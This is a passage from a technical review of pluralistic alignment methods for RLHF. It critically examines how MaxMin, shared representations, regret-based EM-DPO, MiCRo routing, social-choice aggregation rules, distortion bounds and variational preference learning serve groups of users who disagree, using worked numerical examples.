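The win rates are also noisy. With 50 independent verdicts, each has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as the fall from 1:1 to 10:1. (The true count must differ, since 50 verdicts can't produce a figure like 51.97%.) The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars. The fall is more believable because it recurred with two other pairs of groups. For users who wanted very informative answers, the win rate fell from 54.00% to 45.98%, and for users who wanted unfriendly ones, from 52.62% to 45.00%. MaxMin also beat the 1:1 pooled model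 for these two groups, but only by 2 to 3 points.

GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the outputs, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover and satisfy GPT-4's interpretation of a one-sentence instruction. Real people's preferences are unlikely to be so uniform within a group.

### When the worst-served group is small

MaxMin needs enough data from each group to train its separate reward models, because training for the worst-served group does little good if that group's reward model is mostly noise. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank. The minority had to make up about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

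Their remedy is to learn a shared representation from everyone's data and only a few weights from each group's data, much as Park and colleagues did for individuals. Group $u$'s reward parameters are $\theta_u=Bw_u$, where all groups share the matrix $B$ and $w_u$ has $K$ entries. The groups are known in advance rather than inferred.

Mukherjee and colleagues state that the estimation error shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N_u}$ for separate models, where $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$, but with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the shared model, where $N$ is the total. For a 1% minority, that would make the shared model's error bound ten times smaller. From this they derive a theorem that each group's policy loses less reward with the shared model, by at least

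$$\rho_{\min}\,\xi_u-(\text{a term that shrinks as } N \text{ grows}),$$

whenever the two methods produce different policies. Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest prompt, and $\xi_u$ is a minimum difference in reward between responses.

The $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate can't be right for every group. If a group supplies only one comparison, its weights $w_u$ remain almost unknown however much data the other groups provide. Park and colleagues' bound is more plausible in form because one term shrinks with everyone's data and another shrinks only with the group's own data. The theorem also assumes that $\xi_u$ is positive for every reward function the method could choose, but the permitted set includes the zero reward function, for which $\xi_u$ is zero. The idea of sharing is reasonable, but the evidence for it has to come from the experiments.

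In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive, fairly short ones. In the other main task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school maths problems. Both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic ones. Formulas and scoring models generated all the preferences and graded the results. The table gives the minority's average score.

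| Minority share | Reviews, separate (MaxMin) | Reviews, shared | Maths, separate (MaxMin) | Maths, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With true rewards instead of learned ones, MaxMin scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths. The shared model came closer to these scores than separate models did at every minority share on reviews, and at shares up to 10% on maths. Separate models did better on maths at 15% and 20%. In a third test, on chatbot conversations, the minority's win rate differed by only one or two points between the two approaches.

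A bad reward model for the minority can hurt the majority too, because MaxMin optimizes for whichever group appears worst off. With a 1% minority, the majority's score on reviews was 0.445 with separate reward models and 0.693 with the shared one.

The maths results seem to vary a lot between training runs. The separate model's score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, although more data about a group should improve its reward model. The reported margins are about 0.003, so they probably don't include this variation.

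It is also unclear why sharing helped. There were two groups, and the shared layer had two features for reviews and 16 for maths. Two features are enough to represent *any* two linear reward functions, since each feature can be one group's reward. If the underlying language model is frozen, as the theory assumes, the shared model's best possible fit is therefore the same as that of the separate models. The gain must then come from stopping training before the model reaches that fit, while the majority's data still influence the minority's rewards. That influence can be useful when the groups agree on something, and the designers made sure they did here. A separate minority model that starts from the majority's parameters might do just as well, and it would be an easy control to run.

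### Regret instead of reward

Another problem with MaxMin is that it compares rewards between groups, but rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero. Saying that one group's reward is lower than another's is meaningless until someone sets a zero for each group, and more data won't solve this.

| Policy | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
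| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

MaxMin picks B. But adding 3 to all of group 2's rewards describes exactly the same preferences, and MaxMin then picks A.

Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by using regret, the reward a group loses compared with its own best policy $\pi_k^*$:

$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k^*}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k].$$

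Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels when computing regret. Group 1 can get a reward of at most 4 and group 2 at most 2, so policy C has the smallest worst-case regret, 0.7, before and after the change. EM-DPO has already trained a policy that approximates $\pi_k^*$ for each group, and the DPO formula gives that policy's implied rewards, so the method needs no separate reward models. To produce a single policy, it repeatedly measures each group's regret, raises the weights of groups with high regret, and continues DPO training on the reweighted comparisons.

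Using regret does not make the groups' reward scales comparable. A Bradley–Terry reward gap reflects how consistently people choose, so a group that chooses erratically will have small gaps and small regrets, even if its members care as much about the outcome as members of other groups do.

One test simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. The largest regret of any group was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO on pooled data. On a personality questionnaire, the figures were 3.44 and 4.14. These regrets are calculated from the rewards implied by EM-DPO's own policies, so they test the aggregation step but not whether EM-DPO identified the groups correctly.

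Pairwise accuracy is a more independent measure, and it showed only a small improvement on the poll data. The best EM-DPO policy for each country averaged 73.5% across the four countries, against 73.0% for the pooled model. Policies trained with the true country labels reached 74.0%, so there was little to gain. Most of the difference came from Britain, the smallest group at 15% of the data, where accuracy rose from 68.1% to 71.0%.

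### What one comparison per person can hide

All of these methods for finding groups need several choices from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show why with a population in which half the people have reward weights $w$ and the other half have the opposite weights, $-w$. The two halves cancel out, so for every possible pair of responses, 50% of the population prefers each. With only one comparison per person, the data look the same whatever $w$ is, and the same as if everybody flipped a coin, no matter how many people are included.

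Asking each person to choose from three responses distinguishes a divided population from one that chooses at random. Suppose the responses have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for one half of the population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other. Each half picks its favourite 87% of the time and the middle response 12% of the time. Overall, the choices split 44%, 12% and 44%, whereas people choosing at random would pick each response a third of the time. A theorem from econometrics shows more generally that one choice per person among three or more responses determines the whole distribution of reward weights, provided the responses' features vary enough and don't depend on who is choosing.

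The team tested this with simulated users who each made one choice and had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Offering three options instead of two raised EM-DPO's accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Training with the true labels gave accuracies of 71% to 77%. A choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two, which could explain some of the gain.

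Two-way comparisons are insufficient at every dataset size only if each person makes just one comparison, so Chidambaram and colleagues go too far when they make the claim without that condition. Repeated judgements from each person would distinguish this population from people who choose at random, and datasets with many choices per person, such as PRISM and Community Alignment, don't have the problem.

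### Choosing a reward model from the prompt

MiCRo uses the prompt to decide which reward model should apply. Shen and colleagues take a frozen three-billion-parameter reward model and train several new final layers, called heads, on it. A small network, the router, reads the prompt and gives each head a weight $f_k(x)$. The heads and the router train together on the loss

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big),$$

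with a penalty that discourages the router from relying on one head.

The router then trains further on prompts with an added sentence that describes what the user wants, such as a technically accurate explanation. For each labelled example, the router's target weight for head $k$ is the old weight multiplied by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gave to the user's choice. The team set $\tau$ to 0.001 or less. At 0.001, the multiplier for a head that gave 80% is nearly 300,000 times the multiplier for one that gave 79%, so the router in effect learns to pick the best head.

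With 50 labelled examples per criterion, MiCRo reached 82.2% accuracy on RPR, a dataset that judges responses by nine criteria such as humour and clarity, while a pooled model reached 65.9%. On HelpSteer2, where people rated five qualities of each response, MiCRo reached 78.3% and the pooled model 76.3%. But only MiCRo received a sentence describing what the user wanted. Giving that sentence to a single reward model would show how much of the gain comes from having several heads.

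Shen and colleagues also compared MiCRo with a MaxMin-style mixture whose weights ignore the prompt. The mixture scored 78.4% on RPR, but its nine scores are identical to those listed elsewhere in the paper for a mixture trained on HelpSteer2, so one set is probably a mistake. With an eight-billion-parameter reward model instead, the mixture scored 60.6%, the pooled model 62.2%, and MiCRo 84.4%.

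MiCRo's "groups" are criteria, and the same person may want humour at one time and rigour at another. The results support routing by stated intent, but they provide no evidence about whether people fall into distinct types.

### Do people fall into a few groups?

None of these experiments tests that assumption, because the designers built the groups into the data. GPT-4 followed one of two instructions, formulas defined a majority and a minority, and simulated poll respondents differed only by country. The experiments show that the methods can find groups when they exist. Chidambaram and colleagues think real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and needs less data. The 21 real raters in Shashidhar and colleagues' study showed no obvious groups, though the study's reward models were too weak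 to settle whether any existed.

A good fit does not show that groups exist. If people are spread evenly along one dimension, such as how much they value brevity, dividing that range into $K$ equal parts leaves $1/K^2$ of the variance within the parts. Two "groups" would then account for 75% of the differences between people, and three would account for 89%. Confidently assigning people to groups is equally weak evidence, because with enough choices per person, most people will fit one model much better than another.

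The approximation gets worse when people differ in several unrelated ways. Splitting each of five independent dimensions in half accounts for 75% of the variance along each, but it takes $2^5=32$ groups, while a personal model needs only five weights per person. A better test of the assumption that people fall into groups is to compare group weights with personal weights on the same features. Personal weights should add little if the groups are real. If people lie on a spectrum, the advantage of personal weights should grow as each person supplies more choices.

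The experiments mostly avoided the problem of choosing $K$ because their designers already knew the right value. Shen and colleagues varied $K$ and found that five heads were too few for RPR's nine criteria. Adding heads did little harm at first, but the router then needed more labelled examples. The researchers suggest merging heads whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

With real people, a developer can choose the number of groups, $K$, by fitting models with one group, two groups and so on, using several random starts for each, and scoring them on held-out choices from the same people. Fit to the training data can't be used to choose $K$, because the best possible fit never gets worse as $K$ grows. Developers usually choose the smallest $K$ whose held-out score is within run-to-run variation of the best score.

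That rule is risky for minorities. Suppose a separate model would raise accuracy by 20 points for 2% of users. Average accuracy would rise by only 0.4 points, about as much as it can vary between reward models trained with different seeds, so the rule would probably merge those users into a larger group. MaxMin could not then protect them, because they would no longer have their own reward model. A developer who cares about the worst-served users should therefore also compare values of $K$ by accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of people, using one set of choices to identify those people and another to measure accuracy for them.

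## Combining many people's rewards into one

When one chatbot has to serve people who disagree, MaxMin trains it for whichever group it serves worst. A developer could also maximise the average reward, or aim for something in between. Park and colleagues' paper on personal and clustered reward models gives a formula covering this whole range, which a developer can apply after estimating each person's rewards. Ordinary RLHF also has an aggregation rule, although nobody chose it deliberately.

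### From the minimum to the maximum

If a response gives $N$ people rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$, Park and colleagues combine them as

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$, the result is the mean. The result approaches the lowest reward as $\alpha$ falls towards $-\infty$ and the highest as $\alpha$ rises towards $+\infty$.

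Suppose response A gives three people rewards of 3, 3 and 0, while response B gives each of them 1.5.

| $\alpha$ | $-\infty$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | $+\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A scores higher under the mean and B scores higher at $\alpha=-1$, with the ranking switching at about $\alpha=-0.46$. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the formula is roughly the mean plus $\alpha/2$ times the variance of the rewards across people. A has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so $\alpha=-1$ lowers its score by about one point.

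Park and colleagues' rule combines people's rewards for each response, and the policy then maximises the average of the results. MaxMin averages each person's rewards over responses before taking the minimum across people, which can lead to a different policy. Suppose X gives two people rewards of 2 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 2, and Z gives both 0.9. With $\alpha=-\infty$, the rule scores these 0, 0 and 0.9, so the policy picks Z. Under MaxMin, a policy that alternates between X and Y is better, because each person then gets 1 on average.

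### Six axioms

Park and colleagues justify the formula with six axioms from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. They state that, apart from transformations that leave the ranking of responses unchanged, no other rule satisfies all six:

- **Monotonicity:** raising one person's reward and leaving the rest alone improves the result.
- **Symmetry:** it doesn't matter which person gets which reward.
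- **Continuity:** small changes in rewards never make the result jump.
- **Independence of unconcerned agents:** someone who gets the same reward from two responses has no influence on which ranks higher.
- **Translation independence:** adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change the ranking.
- **The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle:** moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap between them narrows, improves the result.

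To check the transfer principle, take one point from someone who gets 3 from response A and give it to the person who gets 0, so that the rewards become 2, 3 and 1. With $\alpha=-1$, the score rises from 1.0 to 1.7. The mean stays at 2.0, and with $\alpha=1$ the score falls from 2.6 to 2.3. So the principle holds strictly only when $\alpha$ is negative. (The paper's own formula for it keeps the gap between the two people fixed instead of their total, which must be a misprint.)

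The rule ranks responses by the sum of $e^{\alpha r_i}/\alpha$, so a small increase in person $i$'s reward counts in proportion to $e^{\alpha r_i}$. With $\alpha=-1$, the increase counts about 20 times as much for someone whose reward is 0 as for someone whose reward is 3. At $\alpha=-\infty$, only the minimum reward matters, so monotonicity fails. Raising one person's reward from 3 to 4 doesn't change the minimum if someone else is at 0. Only finite negative values of $\alpha$ satisfy all six axioms.

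### Comparing rewards between people

This rule satisfies translation independence only if everyone's rewards shift by the same constant. The axiom as printed allows a different constant for each person. A developer would want this stronger version because Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero.

Negative values of $\alpha$ therefore share MaxMin's problem. Adding 3 to both of the third person's rewards in the example leaves that person's choices unchanged, but it changes the winner under $\alpha=-1$ from B to A, by 3.0 to 1.9.

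The mean passes this test, since A leads by 0.5 either way. But its result depends on the units of each person's rewards. Tripling the third person's original rewards makes B win by 2.5 to 2.0. A developer can set the units by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy, but then, as with regret, people who choose consistently count for more than people who choose erratically.

The missing zero also undermines the error bound that Park and colleagues give for the combined reward. Their proof works only if accurate estimates of everyone's reward gaps imply an accurate estimate of the gap in the combined reward. This is true for the mean, but for any other $\alpha$ the constant the proof relies on for this step is infinite, because the same gap between one person's rewards changes the combined reward by different amounts depending on the level of those rewards.

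A product rule based on John Nash's theory of bargaining, which Park and colleagues mention as an alternative, doesn't require people's rewards to share a zero or units. It measures each person's gain over the response they rate worst, then multiplies those gains together. Suppose there is also a response C that gives everyone 0. Then A scores $3\times3\times0=0$ and B scores $1.5^3\approx3.4$, and no shift or positive rescaling of one person's rewards can change the order. But the ranking depends heavily on the worst response. If someone adds a response that gives the third person −3 and the others 0, the order reverses, with A scoring 27 and B about 10. A language model can nearly always produce something worse, so a developer would have to choose which response to measure gains from, and that choice could decide the result.

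### Pooling opinions instead of rewards

Park and colleagues also propose skipping the reward models. Each labeller $i$ spreads 100% over the candidate responses, giving response $a$ the share $P_i(a)$, and the pooled opinion is

$$P(a)\ \propto\ \Big(\sum_{i=1}^N P_i(a)^\alpha\Big)^{1/\alpha},$$

rescaled to add up to one. With $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary average, at $\alpha=0$ it becomes the geometric mean, and at $-\infty$ it takes each response's lowest share. The method then draws a "chosen" response from the pooled opinion and trains with DPO as usual.

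They prove that this gives the same answer as combining rewards if people follow the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options. In that model $P_i(a)=e^{r_i(a)}/Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is the sum of $e^{r_i}$ over the candidates. If everyone has the same $Z_i$, substituting this into the pooling formula gives $P(a)\propto e^{\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r(a))}$. The theorem asks only that people's rewards share a lower bound, but the proof needs equal $Z_i$, which is a much stronger condition. (At $\alpha=0$ the $Z_i$ cancel, so no condition is needed.)

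The three people in the example don't meet this condition. Under the model, they give A probabilities of 82%, 82% and 18%. With $\alpha=-1$, pooling these opinions gives A 61%, while combining the rewards gives B 62%. Two people lean toward A and one leans equally strongly toward B, so pooling favors A at every finite $\alpha$. Pooling can't take into account that A leaves the third person with nothing, because the probabilities don't contain the level of the rewards.

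### When labellers misreport

Labellers who know the rule may be able to gain by lying. In Park and colleagues' example, one labeller's honest opinion of two answers is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). With $\alpha=-\infty$, the lowest shares are 0.2 and 0.4, so the pooled opinion is (1/3, 2/3). If the lone labeller instead reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest shares become 0.2 and 2/15, and the pooled opinion becomes (0.6, 0.4), which matches that labeller's honest opinion.

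This works no matter how many labellers disagree. The ordinary average is much harder to move. With five labellers, the most extreme lie raises the first answer's share from 28%, the result of an honest report, to 36%. With a thousand labellers, the same lie would move the average by only 0.04 percentage points. Protecting the minority therefore makes manipulation easier. At $\alpha\le0$, any labeller can veto an answer by giving it a share of zero.

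The proposed remedy is to charge labellers for the harm they do to everyone else, as in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory. Choose a measure of distance $d$ between opinions, and let the pooled opinion $p^*$ be the one with the smallest total distance to the reports. Labeller $i$ pays

$$c_i=\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p^*)-\min_p\sum_{j\ne i}d(P_j,p),$$

which is how much further the others end up from the pooled opinion than they would have been without $i$. A labeller's total loss is their own distance from $p^*$ plus this charge. Nothing labeller $i$ reports can change the subtracted term, so $i$ wants the smallest total distance between $p^*$, the others' reports and $i$'s true opinion. The rule delivers exactly that when $i$ tells the truth.

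With five labellers, the ordinary average and KL divergence as the distance, the lone labeller has a distance of 0.22 and a charge of 0.07 if they report honestly, for a total of 0.29. If they report (1, 0) instead, the distance falls to 0.12 but the charge rises to 0.24, so the total rises to 0.36.

The proof assumes that labellers trade money against how close the result is to their opinion, at a known rate. Somebody also has to collect the charges. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or an AI company through its payments to labellers. The mechanism doesn't stop labellers from coordinating their reports.

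None of this has much experimental support yet. Park and colleagues tested their reward aggregation on Reddit summaries with five values of $\alpha$, but the rewards they combined represented accuracy, coverage and coherence rather than different people's preferences. They report sample summaries but no accuracy figures, so the experiment can't show whether any value of $\alpha$ serves a divided population better than a pooled model.

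### The rule hidden in ordinary pooling

As Shirali and colleagues found for DPO, pooling ranks responses by their Borda count, or average win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had already proved this for Bradley–Terry reward models, assuming that the model can give each response any reward and that every pair is equally common in the data. At the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each response must equal its actual average win rate:

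$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b \Pr(a\succ b).$$

The left side rises with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count gets a higher reward.

Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the 20% of users who have low incomes and −1 to everyone else, who find it a nuisance. Its average value is 1.2, but if people choose what they prefer, 80% of comparisons will favour leaving it out, and the chatbot will leave it out too.

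If choices contain no noise, the Borda count effectively replaces each person's reward for a response with the response's percentile in that person's ranking of all responses, then averages the percentiles across people. This puts everyone on the same scale but discards how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think that is always bad, since a rule that favored whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also show that the Borda count ranks responses in the same order as average reward when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response.

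The Borda count gives labellers a reason to lie as well. Suppose three of five people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. A response gets one point each time a person ranks it above another response, so A gets 8, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two B supporters claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 and B wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response, which should be wide where raters disagree. They tested this on Anthropic's dataset of chatbot comparisons, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful response higher for 25.1% of "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from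 68.2% to 66.2%. Like a negative $\alpha$, this method penalises responses people disagree about, and it needs no rater identifiers. But the disagreement here came from giving raters two different sets of instructions, and it may be easier to detect than disagreement that comes from differences in taste.

### Preferences that everyone shares

If everybody prefers one response to another, any sensible rule should rank it higher. Social choice theorists call this Pareto optimality, and the Borda count satisfies it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a pooled reward model can violate it if the rewards are linear in a fixed set of features, as they are when developers freeze the language model and train only a final layer. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of other convex losses. These models also fail pairwise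 majority consistency, which requires a rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if a linear reward can produce that ranking.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with one person and three responses. The responses have features $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,0)$ and $c=(-0.01,\,0.01)$, and the person's weights are $(0.2,\,1)$. Their rewards are 0.2, 0 and 0.008, so they rank $a$ first, then $c$, then $b$. If a reward model's weight vector must have length 1, the best fit is very close to $(1,0)$, which scores $c$ at about −0.01, below $b$. Separating $a$ from the other two reduces the loss most, and misordering $b$ and $c$ barely increases it because their features are so similar. With several people, no explicit limit on the weights is necessary, because those who disagree with a large reward gap already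 penalise it.

Ge and colleagues propose replacing the loss function with a rule that scores each response by how many others it beats by majority vote. The rule then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring response that a linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. It satisfies both axioms, but it requires the majority's choice on every pair of candidates, and the paper contains no experiments. A later paper, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), gives an algorithm that produced fewer violations of both axioms than a linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real data.

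A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy construct violations for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. For linear rewards, they recover Pareto optimality by changing the data so that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, but majority consistency can still fail.

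It is unclear how much this matters for RLHF. The constructions reverse a preference between two responses with nearly identical features, so a policy that picks the wrong one may be only slightly worse. Large groups of raters also rarely agree unanimously. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

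Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a method's distortion. This is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the worst case over all populations. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model in which rewards are $\beta$ times utilities, with the same $\beta$ for everyone. These assumptions determine how one person's utilities compare with another's.

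Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose $\beta=5$, and 20% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response, while the other 80% get 0.1 from every response except A. The average utility of A is 0.2, and that of any other response is 0.08. But A wins almost exactly half its comparisons, because the minority already chooses A nearly every time, so their choices can't show the full strength of their preference, while the majority's mild preference against A still affects theirs. With a minority of about 19.9%, A would win exactly half. If each person supplies only one comparison, no method could then tell which of many responses is A, and picking one at random would give an average utility about 2.5 times lower than picking A.

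The general lower bound on distortion is $\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$, and Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons, instead of fitting rewards. For RLHF without a limit on how far the policy can move, Gölz and colleagues prove only that the distortion is at most the square of that lower bound, but they also show that it is strictly worse than Nash learning's.

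| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

With a limit on KL divergence, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$ when most comparisons involve a popular response that the starting model almost never produces. RLHF then ranks the remaining responses by how often they beat the popular one, which may have little to do with their average utility.

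These results are worst cases over hypothetical populations, so they don't predict how much a real chatbot loses. When each person supplies several comparisons, the lower bound applies only to methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response in head-to-head majority votes. A method that took into account which choices came from the same person might do better.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a good average can hide a bad result for some group. Their algorithm achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap, provided that the policy can depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, giving the algorithm one simulated comparison per person in the training data and measuring welfare from other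 people's ratings. On average, the distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which did worse than serving the coffees at random (1.12). Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and deliberately included some with unusual tastes, so arbitrary groups might gain less.

### Keeping the disagreement

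A developer can keep several reward models that together reproduce people's disagreement, instead of combining everyone's preferences into one reward. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) call such a set pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward models that score one higher equals the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people prefer A to B, seven out of ten reward models should score A higher. They learn the set from these percentages, without rater identifiers or predefined groups, and prove that a small set without extreme outliers can accurately represent a varied population.

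Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, suggest training a policy on each reward model and then either picking a policy at random for each answer or showing the user several answers. Picking at random can satisfy fewer people. If 70% of people always want A and 30% always want B, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 70% of users. One that gives A 70% of the time and B otherwise satisfies only $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$, because the majority loses more than the minority gains. Showing both answers would satisfy everyone who doesn't mind the extra reading.

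Shapira and colleagues report that the learned sets matched people's splits better than a single deterministic reward model did. That baseline is easy to beat, since a deterministic model predicts a 100–0 split on every pair. A pooled Bradley–Terry model would be a fairer comparison because it outputs probabilities, so it can also predict splits such as 70–30.

Matching the split on every pair doesn't guarantee that any of the reward models reflects a real person's preferences. Suppose one prompt offers a brief or a long answer and another offers a formal or a casual one. Half the population wants brief and formal answers, and the other half wants long and casual ones. A set of two reward models, one that scores brief and casual answers higher and one that scores long and formal answers higher, is perfectly calibrated on both pairs, but neither model matches anyone in the population. Ruling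 this out requires knowing which choices came from the same person.

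## Inferring a person's preferences from a few examples

When a developer knows which choices came from the same person, a few of them may be enough to predict the rest. Park and colleagues fit new user weights for each new person. Another approach is to train a second network, called an encoder, to turn a few of a person's comparisons into a description of their preferences. The reward model takes this description as an extra input, so the developer doesn't have to fit new weights for each person.

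### A hidden vector for each person

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which describes a person's preferences with a vector $z$. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of $z$, rather than a single value, because a few comparisons may leave a lot of doubt about what someone likes. The reward model then receives a $z$ drawn at random from the resulting distribution and calculates $r(x,y,z)$.

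The encoder and the reward model train together. If $D_u$ stands for the comparisons the encoder reads from person $u$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and rejected responses in another comparison by the same person, training maximises the average over people of

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

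The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective, except that the rewards depend on $z$. It improves when the encoder's output helps predict the person's other choices.

The second term penalises the encoder's distribution $q$ for differing from a fixed starting distribution $p$, usually a standard normal for each entry. An entry with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ then adds $\frac12(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2)$ to the KL divergence. This is 2.3 for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and zero for a standard normal. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving every user an unrelated vector, so nearby vectors should represent similar preferences.

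With $\beta=1$, the objective is a lower bound on the log of the choice's average probability over all possible vectors, which is too hard to compute directly. Developers usually choose a much smaller $\beta$.

### Putting users' rewards on one scale

Poddar and colleagues also train a single policy that takes $z$ as an input and adapts to each user. But different values of $z$ can produce rewards on very different scales. If a user always makes the same choice, a larger reward gap always fits slightly better, so the size of the gaps depends on incidental details of training. Users with large gaps can then dominate the policy's training.

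Their solution is to replace each reward with the predicted probability that this user would prefer the response to a random alternative $y'$:

$$\tilde r(x,y,z)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\big].$$

If one user's rewards for three responses are 0, 1 and 2 and another's are 0, 10 and 20, the second user's range is ten times as wide. Rescaling each user's rewards against the same three responses changes the ranges to 0.41 and 0.67. The rescaled rewards are Borda counts calculated separately for each person.

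In a simulated maze, policies trained with these rescaled rewards reached the user's preferred goal more often than policies trained with raw rewards or rewards rescaled in two other ways. Poddar and colleagues didn't train a chatbot this way. Their language experiments measure only pairwise accuracy, which the rescaling doesn't change because it preserves each user's ranking.

### Results with simulated users

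All the users in these experiments were simulated. The Pets dataset has two types of user who agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. The other datasets come from UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot responses that GPT-4 scored on four qualities. Each user prefers whichever response scores higher on one quality. UF-P-2 has users who care about helpfulness or honesty, and UF-P-4 adds users who care about truthfulness or following instructions.

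| Dataset | Language model | Pooled | VPL | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% | 3 |
| Pets, cats against dogs | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% | 3 |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | 3 |
| UF-P-2 | Llama2-7B | 47.2% | 76.4% | 1 |
| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% | 3 |

The 25-point gain on UF-P-2 is far larger than run-to-run variation, but it depends on how the team built the dataset. They kept only pairs on which the two types of user disagree, so a pooled model can do no better than chance. If users disagreed on a tenth of all pairs, the same gain on those pairs would raise overall accuracy by only 2.5 points.

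The encoder's task was also easy. Because the users disagree about every pair in UF-P-2, a single answer reveals which type someone is. The encoder received answers to eight questions from a fixed list, which had 100 questions for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama2-7B, so it could learn which answers go with which type. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed list is a limitation. They also set $\beta$ to zero on UltraFeedback, which removes the penalty, so these results don't test the complete objective.

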